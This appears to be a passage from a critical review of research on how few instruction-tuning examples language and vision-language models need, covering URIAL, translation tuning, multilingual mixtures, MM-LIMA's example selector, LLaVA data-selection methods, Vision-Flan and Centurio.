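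They compared this with the developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models: Llama 3.1 8B, EuroLLM 9B (a model built for European languages) and Latxa 8B (a Llama model with further pretraining in Basque). Each model answered 800 ordinary requests and 200 unsafe ones. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The quality score below is the average of its grades for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement.

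| Model and language | Quality: no examples / URIAL / tuned | Response language: URIAL / tuned | Safety: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 3.45 / 3.85 / 4.62 | not graded | 4.79 / 4.93 |
| Llama, Spanish | 3.25 / 3.79 / 4.47 | 4.90 / 4.99 | 3.69 / 4.93 |
| Llama, French | 3.10 / 3.75 / 4.45 | 4.74 / 4.93 | 4.88 / 4.85 |
| EuroLLM, English | 3.78 / 4.27 / 4.29 | not graded | 4.98 / 5.00 |
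| EuroLLM, Spanish | 3.13 / 4.09 / 4.46 | 4.93 / 4.97 | 4.82 / 4.99 |
| EuroLLM, French | 3.06 / 4.12 / 4.43 | 4.92 / 4.88 | 4.95 / 4.99 |
| Latxa, Basque | 2.98 / 3.99 / 4.57 | 4.89 / 4.93 | 4.39 / 4.56 |

(The paper's appendix repeats the Spanish quality scores in the row for EuroLLM with URIAL in English. The 4.27 here comes from its comparison of model sizes.)

Three examples were enough for nearly perfect response-language agreement, even in Basque. This fits the earlier finding that a few worked examples in the prompt stopped Command R from switching languages. Safety also required few examples in most cases. The exception was Llama in Spanish, where increasing the number of examples from three to 12 raised the safety grade from 3.69 to 4.85.

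Ponce and Etchegoyhen report that URIAL trails tuning in quality by more outside English, which would suggest that tuning adds more in languages the model knows less well. Their scores show a wider gap only for EuroLLM, where it grows from 0.02 points in English to 0.37 in Spanish and 0.31 in French. For Llama, it shrinks slightly, from 0.77 in English to 0.68 in Spanish and 0.70 in French. Only half of EuroLLM's increase comes from URIAL scoring lower in Spanish and French than in English. The other half comes from the tuned model scoring higher.

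Part of the gap also depends on using only three examples. With six, EuroLLM came within 0.06 points of the tuned version in French, and with 12 it came within 0.12 points in Spanish. Llama's gap roughly halved in Spanish with 12 examples but barely changed in French. Using 24 examples often made results worse.

The remaining evidence weighs against the style-only claim but doesn't settle it. The base models usually fall furthest short in depth, which a model can improve partly by writing longer answers. The tuned Llama and Latxa models also led by about half a point in factual accuracy, which is harder to dismiss as style. However, the comparison is between three examples in a prompt and a developer's whole training process, which for Llama included learning from human preferences. A base model may also know more than three examples can bring out.

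Model size matters here, as it seemed to in the European experiment. In English, the gap for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was 1.50 points, about twice that of the 8B model. With URIAL, the small model failed to stop writing in 13.4% of its responses, usually because it was repeating itself, while its tuned version always stopped.

### Small sets for translation and reasoning

Translation is a good test of whether a model that does poorly when prompted actually lacks an ability. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the base version of Llama 2 7B up to three sample translations in the prompt, and it did worse than Meta's chat version. Tuning the base model on 16 sentence pairs instead brought a large improvement. With 32 pairs, or three to four for each of ten translation directions, it matched or beat three general-purpose chat models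 across 11 directions.

Llama 2 must already have had most of this ability, which the prompt failed to bring out. Some of the quality that URIAL missed may also have been in the model without its prompt bringing it out. More data helped only slightly. Going from 32 to 1,024 pairs added about 2 points on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs here from 0 to 100, and increasing to 75,000 pairs added another 0.5.

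After tuning on 1,024 German-to-English pairs, the model translated all the other tested languages into English nearly as well as one tuned on all ten translation directions. But the same training damaged translation out of English. The model often repeated the English sentence it was supposed to translate, apparently because it had learned that its output should always be English.

Bad examples can mislead a model in a similar way. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the German translations with word-for-word ones, the model began translating word for word from other languages too, including Chinese. As few as 32 faulty pairs could lower the scores. Errors did much less harm in the source sentences than in the translations, and less harm in Hausa translations than in German ones. The team attributes the Hausa result to Llama 2's Hausa being too weak for it to pick up the mistakes.

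The Hausa and Icelandic results also help show whether a small tuning set works in a language that was very rare in pretraining, which the Llama 2 experiments left open. Zhu and colleagues tuned the model on 1,024 pairs between English and each of these languages. It improved a little and produced text in the right language, but its translations often strayed far from the original meaning. The result fits LIMA's account of pretraining but limits the data-efficiency claim where it matters most, because the people who most need a cheap way to adapt a model often speak languages like these.

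In mathematical reasoning, tuning on a small English dataset improved accuracy in many languages. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines s1, a group of Qwen2.5 models tuned on 1,000 English science and mathematics problems with long worked solutions. On MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages, the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.0%. The model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 57.2% in Swahili, its weakest language, and from 67.6% to 83.2% in French.

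This gain is hard to call stylistic, although the model probably learned a habit more than any new mathematics. Its answers became more than five times as long, and it mostly reasoned in English while quoting phrases from the original question. Its understanding of those phrases must have come from earlier training, since the 1,000 examples were all in English. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so this does not test whether 1,000 examples can turn a base model into an assistant.

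More data did not necessarily produce a better multilingual model. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which trained on 800,000 English and Chinese examples, averaged 67.4% on the same test but scored only 22.4% in both Swahili and Telugu. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* attributes this to forgetting, since long training on two languages may have damaged the others. The two models differ in more than the size of their tuning sets, so I would treat forgetting as a likely explanation, not an established one.

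Allowing the 14B s1 model up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500 raised its accuracy in languages other than English by 9.4 points, but the 1.5B model gained only 1.8 points. Longer reasoning did not consistently help outside science and mathematics, and it sometimes hurt performance on questions that depend on cultural knowledge.

### Adding languages and adding data

Shaham's and Kew's teams kept the size of the tuning set fixed and replaced English examples with ones in other languages. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, kept all the English data and added translations of it. Their 220 training runs combined two tasks, 22 language mixtures and five base models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics, tested on MGSM, and API calling, in which the model has to turn a request into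 a correctly written command for other software.

Adding one language to English usually helped, including in languages that were not in the tuning set:

| Tested on | Median gain, API calling (points) | Median gain, mathematics (points) | Comparisons in which two languages beat English alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% |
| Other non-English languages | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% |
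| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% |

The gain in English is the most surprising. In Shaham's experiment, English scores fell gradually as other languages made up more of the tuning set. Dhaliwal and colleagues saw no such trade-off in most of their runs, which suggests the earlier decline came from losing English examples rather than from conflict between languages. The main exception was the smallest model, which got slightly worse at API calling once the mixture included more than four or five languages.

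However, each added language came with 10,000 more mathematics examples or about 3,200 more API examples. The experiment tests whether language diversity helps when data is plentiful, and doesn't directly test whether a small set is enough. Translating the same problems adds no new content, but it still gives the model more training on each pass through the data, which may account for some of the gain.

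The European experiment had the same problem. Weber and colleagues report that tuning on all the languages together improved scores by up to 9.9%, or 0.99 points on their ten-point scale. But the five-language set that produced this gain was five times as large as the Italian set it was compared with. When they instead split the usual number of Bactrian-X examples among the five languages, the 7B model did worse than when tuned on one language.

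Language diversity did seem to have some benefit of its own in the 220 runs. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared models tuned on six or nine languages with models tuned on only two, one of which was the test language. For Spanish and Japanese, the largest models did at least as well with the broader mixture, even though it left out the test language. For Bengali and Swahili, models more often needed examples in the test language. With nine other languages in the mixture, performance matched training on the test language in 62.5% of comparisons and never exceeded it.

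This is substantial cross-lingual transfer on tasks with checkable answers, whereas the Llama 2 experiments, which tuned on ordinary conversations, found none in reasoning. The transfer doesn't settle the style-only claim, though. An API call has to match the expected one exactly, so better formatting can account for some of the improvement, and the team did not check how often the base models could solve the mathematics problems in repeated attempts.

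Developers who want a general multilingual assistant still use far more data than LIMA did. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) released 502,818 instruction-response pairs in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and used them to tune nine base models. Their dataset is about 500 times as large as LIMA's, though they cite LIMA to support the view that quality matters more than volume.

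They have some evidence for that view at this scale. Adding other public data to reach 1.6 million examples raised the average score on multilingual tests for five of the nine models and lowered it for four. But they never tried a small subset, so their results can't show whether half a million examples were necessary. Language had a more consistent effect. Seven of the nine models scored higher on the multilingual average when tuned on their collection than on the original English versions of its source data.

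The collection's contents help explain its size. It covers tasks such as summarising, reading tables, answering questions from documents and refusing harmful requests. The part devoted to explicit constraints on form has 15,000 examples in each language and takes its constraints from IFEval. When researchers measured the hypothesis in bits, they found that IFEval required unusually long programs.

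## Two hundred examples for a vision-language model: InstructionGPT-4, now MM-LIMA

In *MM-LIMA*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) applied LIMA's idea to MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model. They tuned it on 200 examples and reported better scores than with the usual 3,439. This test is narrower than LIMA's because MiniGPT-4's language model could already follow instructions and the tuning didn't change it.

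### What MiniGPT-4's second stage changes

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is by a different team from the one behind the translation experiments. It uses a single-layer projector to join an existing image encoder to Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA. Both stages of training update only the projector, while the encoder and Vicuna stay frozen.

In the first stage, the team trained the projector on about 5 million images with short captions. The resulting model could talk about pictures, but it sometimes repeated itself, broke off mid-sentence or drifted off the subject. To make its language more natural, the team had it describe 5,000 images at length, used ChatGPT to clean up the descriptions, and kept about 3,500 after checking them by hand. In the second stage, the team trained the projector on these descriptions for 400 steps, with 12 examples per step, which took about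 seven minutes on one graphics processor.

In a test on 100 images, the second stage cut the share of failed descriptions from 35% to 2% and the share of failed poems from 32% to 1%, although the training set contained no poems. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the terse captions of the first stage had distorted the model's language, and that the second stage corrected this.

This is close to LIMA's explanation, and the frozen language model makes it more convincing. The tuning cannot have taught Vicuna to write poems, because it only changed the input that Vicuna receives. However, the projector may also have learned to pass on more visual detail, so the change may not have been only in style. The same descriptions did little for BLIP-2, which kept giving short answers. It has the same image encoder but a weaker language model.

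MM-LIMA repeats this second stage with fewer examples, so it does not test whether a small set can turn a base model into an assistant. The set also lacks the varied prompts that helped in LIMA's experiments, since nearly every instruction is a version of "Describe this image in detail."

### How the selector picks 200 examples

Zhou and colleagues curated LIMA's examples by hand. Wei and colleagues built an automatic selector instead, which works in five steps:

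1. Sort the 3,439 examples into 30 clusters of 114 similar examples.
2. Tune a separate copy of MiniGPT-4 on each cluster and test it on four sets of questions about images (GQA, IconQA, OKVQA and ScienceQA). The average score becomes the cluster's quality label.
3. Compute five indicators for every example. They are the CLIP score (how closely the description matches the image, according to a model called CLIP), the description's length, a score from a model trained on human preferences, a grade from GPT-4, which does not see the image, and a summary of the image and text in six numbers.
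4. Train a small attention network to predict each cluster's quality label from the indicators of its examples.
5. Sort the images again, this time into ten groups, and take the examples with the highest predicted quality from each group. Larger groups supply more examples, so a group of 500 would supply 200 × 500 / 3,439, or about 29.

The method saves data only in the final training run. Getting the quality labels requires training on 30 × 114 = 3,420 of the 3,439 examples, as well as test questions with known answers. The experiment therefore shows that 200 examples can be enough once someone has written and tried out thousands, but leaves open whether a developer could have written only 200 in the first place.

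The network also had only 30 quality labels to learn from. They spanned just 2.18 points, from 29.51 to 31.69, and some of that spread may be due to chance.

### MM-LIMA against the full set and random choice

The team compared three versions of the model. MME has yes-or-no questions in 14 categories and a maximum score of 2,800. MMBench has nearly 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The last row averages scores on four visual question answering (VQA) datasets, most of which involve reading text in pictures.

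| Test | Full set (3,439) | Random 200 | Selected 200 (MM-LIMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 625.20 | 527.26 | 648.26 |
| MMBench | 29.87 | 23.95 | 31.42 |
| VQA average | 20.54 | 19.87 | 22.30 |

MM-LIMA's lead over the full set is fragile. Its total MME score was 23.06 points higher, but its Artwork score alone was 27 points higher, at 50.50 versus 23.50. MM-LIMA is 3.94 points behind on the other 13 categories combined (author's calculation). One dataset, VizWiz, accounts for about 63% of the VQA gain (author's calculation).

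Both models also score lower on MME than random guessing would. Each category is scored out of 200, by adding the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. Random guessing would earn about 50 + 25 = 75 points per category, or 1,050 in total (author's calculation). Answering "yes" every time would earn 700, because each image comes with one "yes" question and one "no" question. Models that score below 700 must often fail to give a clear yes or no. The MME differences may therefore partly reflect how well each model follows the answer format.

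The elaborate selector may not have been necessary either. Choosing examples from the ten image groups by CLIP score alone requires none of the 30 tuning runs. It gave a VQA average of 22.44, slightly above the selector's 22.30, and an MME score of 623.05, almost equal to the full set's (author's calculation from the published gains).

The selector's success also depended on its number of attention layers. With one layer instead of two, the MME score dropped to 521.10, below the average for random selection. Wei and colleagues chose two layers because that design scored best on MME and VQA, the same tests they use to compare MM-LIMA with MiniGPT-4. This makes MM-LIMA look better in the comparison than it would on new tests.

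GPT-4 also compared the two models' answers to 60 questions about 24 images, judging each pair in both orders. MM-LIMA won 26, tied 18 and lost 16. If the models were equally good, the 42 comparisons that weren't ties would split at least this unevenly about one time in six (author's calculation).

The clearest result is the gap between the selected and random sets. Random choice did worse than the full set on all three tests, so the experiment supports choosing examples well rather than simply using fewer. Repetition may have made the random sets look worse. The team kept MiniGPT-4's training settings, and if these included the 400 steps, the model saw each of the 200 examples about 24 times, compared with 1.4 times for the full set (author's calculation). The comparison also leaves out the model before second-stage training, so it doesn't show how much any of the three sets improved it.

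### Selection from larger sets

MM-LIMA is weak compared with slightly later models. LLaVA-1.5, an open model tuned on 665,000 examples, scores 64.3 on MMBench, about twice as high as MM-LIMA. Researchers have since studied how much of this larger set is necessary.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, first tuned a reference model on a small part of the data. For every example s, they then computed a gradient g(s), which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. They valued an example by how closely its gradient agrees with those of other examples of the same task:

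value of s = average over other examples s′ of g(s) · g(s′) / (|g(s)| |g(s′)|)

An example whose gradient points the same way as most others helps the model learn the whole task. The selection method favors such examples and gives a larger share of the set to harder tasks, which have larger gradients. Tuning on 100,000 examples chosen this way, about 15% of the total, gave 100.3% of the full set's average score across eight benchmarks, compared with 95.2% for a random 15%.

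Three newer methods use other signals. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ScalSelect*, chose examples that together preserve the main patterns in the model's internal representation of the data. Dong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *OnceSelect*, favoured examples that a small classifier found hard to categorise. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DICS*, measured how much the image helps a model predict the response:

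image value = exp(loss without the image − loss with the image)

The loss is high when the model assigns the response a low probability. If adding the image lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.3, the value is exp(0.7), or about 2. If the model can predict the response just as well without the image, the value is about 1. Hong and colleagues combined this with a similar measure of how well the response fits the instruction.

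All four teams tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, though on different benchmarks:

| Selection by | Share of examples kept | Random choice (% of full-set score) | Selected (% of full-set score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 15% | 95.2 | 100.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 16% | 95.7 | 97.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | 15% | 95.7 | 99.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | 25% | 96.7 | 101.4 |

Much of the data is redundant, since a random sixth of it gives about 95% of the full score. Careful selection adds another two to five points. But selection can also do worse than random choice, as when Wu and colleagues selected by length and got only 83.1%. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports the same problem for many text-model methods when they select from very large pools. Selecting examples by CLIP score, which measures how well image and text match, worked well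 for MM-LIMA and gave 98.7% in tests by Hong and colleagues, more than several complicated methods.

These averages can hide losses. The 99.2% that Dong and colleagues report includes a 13% gain on the reasoning part of MME. Without that part, the average is 97.5% (author's calculation).

The sets are also small only in relative terms, since 100,000 examples is 100 times LIMA's total. The average reported by Wu and colleagues rose slowly as the number of selected examples increased, unlike the flat curve that LIMA found. It was 95.3% with 50,000 examples, 97.9% with 100,000, 99.7% with 300,000 and 101.2% with 400,000.

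Results on newer models are harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues report that their 15% subset gave 106.7% of the full-set score on Qwen3-VL-4B and 105.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Both models had already been through instruction tuning, and the comparison omits their scores without further tuning, so it is unclear whether the tuning improved them. The full set may have damaged them more than the subset did. The choice of examples clearly mattered on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where the 4B model scored 69.1 after tuning on the full set, 70.4 after a random 15% and 84.2 after the selected 15%.

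Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the pretrained version of InternVL3-8B. A selected quarter of their 6 million examples produced a better model than the whole set. However, in their best comparison with the developers' own tuned version, their model reached 94.5% of that version's performance, using 5.1 million examples against 21.7 million.

Most of these methods need a complete set of instructions and responses before they can select examples, so they save computing time but not the work of writing examples. *Filter Images First, Generate Instructions Later* (2025) describes a method that selects the images first, so developers need to create instructions for only 15% of them. The method beat random selection by 2.2 points on LLaVA-1.5's data, which makes it a better guide than MM-LIMA to what a developer starting with few examples could achieve.

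### Vision-Flan: format and ability

Benchmark averages are weak evidence of whether tuning changes only style. *Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence because it tunes a model on two kinds of data in turn and tests the model after each.

Vision-Flan started with a LLaVA model that had learned to connect images to text but had no instruction tuning on images. The researchers first tuned it on 1.66 million human-labelled examples from 187 academic tasks, such as reading text, identifying aircraft and solving geometry problems. The answers were often only a few words long. They then tuned it on 1,000 examples with longer, conversational answers written by GPT-4.

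| Test | Before instruction tuning | After 187 tasks | After 1,000 GPT-4-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (open questions) | 32.4 | 38.5 | 78.3 |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 45.0 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| MME, perception (yes or no) | 936.3 | 1,537.8 | 1,490.6 |
| POPE (is an object in the image?) | 51.9 | 85.9 | 86.1 |

The 1,000 examples doubled the score on LLaVA-Bench, which rewards the full, helpful answers people prefer, but slightly lowered the scores on MMBench and MME. Using more GPT-4-written examples, up to 158,000, reduced the LLaVA-Bench score and made the model more likely to say that a picture contained objects it didn't. For this kind of data, both of LIMA's claims look about right. The score on MM-Vet, another test with open answers, rose from 33.4 to 38.0, but this is harder to interpret because it could reflect better understanding or just fuller answers.

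The academic tasks, by contrast, barely changed the LLaVA-Bench score but greatly improved accuracy on the other tests. With all 187 tasks, the MMBench score rose from 58.8 at about 100,000 examples to 63.5 at about 200,000 and 69.8 at 1.66 million. Because the tasks and the source of the data stayed the same, this is good evidence against the data-efficiency claim for visual skills. Variety also mattered, as it did for LIMA. Spreading about 100,000 examples over 187 tasks instead of 10 raised the MME score from 723.9 to 1,314.3.

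Xu and colleagues also tuned one part of the model at a time. Tuning only the projector raised the MMBench score from 45.0 to 52.4, while tuning only the language model raised it to 69.2. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly helps the language model make sense of visual features. Such a change goes well beyond style, although some of the improvement may come from learning to answer with a letter or a plain yes or no. Without repeated sampling of the untuned model, we can't tell whether tuning created the ability or drew out one the model already had. The result also suggests that MM-LIMA had little room to improve, since MiniGPT-4's training changes only the projector.

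### How many languages a vision-language model needs

In text models, a few non-English examples often improved responses in many languages. Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Centurio*, tested whether this also works with images. They tuned a LLaVA-style model on about 770,000 examples, keeping the total fixed while they changed the mix of languages. Half of the examples they could translate stayed in English, and the rest went into machine translation. They grouped the test languages into five tiers by how much data exists for each, and measured how often the model captioned a picture in the requested language:

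| Tuning languages | Best-resourced tier (%) | Middle tier (%) | Least-resourced tier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| English and 6 others | 99.1 | 82.2 | 39.1 |
| English and 99 others | 98.2 | 95.4 | 72.9 |

Training on six widely used languages largely solved the problem for the middle tier, but the least-resourced languages needed more. On tasks where the language of the answer didn't matter, the gains from training on 99 languages were much smaller. Scores rose from 36.3 to 39.1 in the middle tier and from 33.0 to 36.1 in the lowest, while scores in the highest tier hardly changed. As with Llama 2, much of the benefit came from answering in the right language.

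Geigle and colleagues also varied the share of English in the 100-language mixture. At 90% English, each other language had only about 620 examples (author's calculation). The best-resourced tier's average over all tasks still rose from 28.5 to 34.1, close to the 34.4 it reached at 50% English. The least-resourced tier's average rose only from 14.4 to 15.9, compared with 19.3 at 50% English. Most tiers did best with 25% to 75% English. As in the PaLM 2 experiment, though, these few examples were added to a large English set.

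For less-resourced languages, the earlier training stage sometimes mattered more. Adding a captioning stage in English raised the second-lowest tier's score only from 32.6 to 33.3, but the score reached 39.5 when half of the captions were in other languages. This fits LIMA's view that abilities come mostly from earlier training.

Reading text inside images was harder to improve. The team added about 5,000 artificial images of text per language, which quickly helped with languages in the Latin alphabet but not with those in other scripts. A few thousand examples were not enough to teach the model to recognise an unfamiliar script, which is an ability rather than a style.
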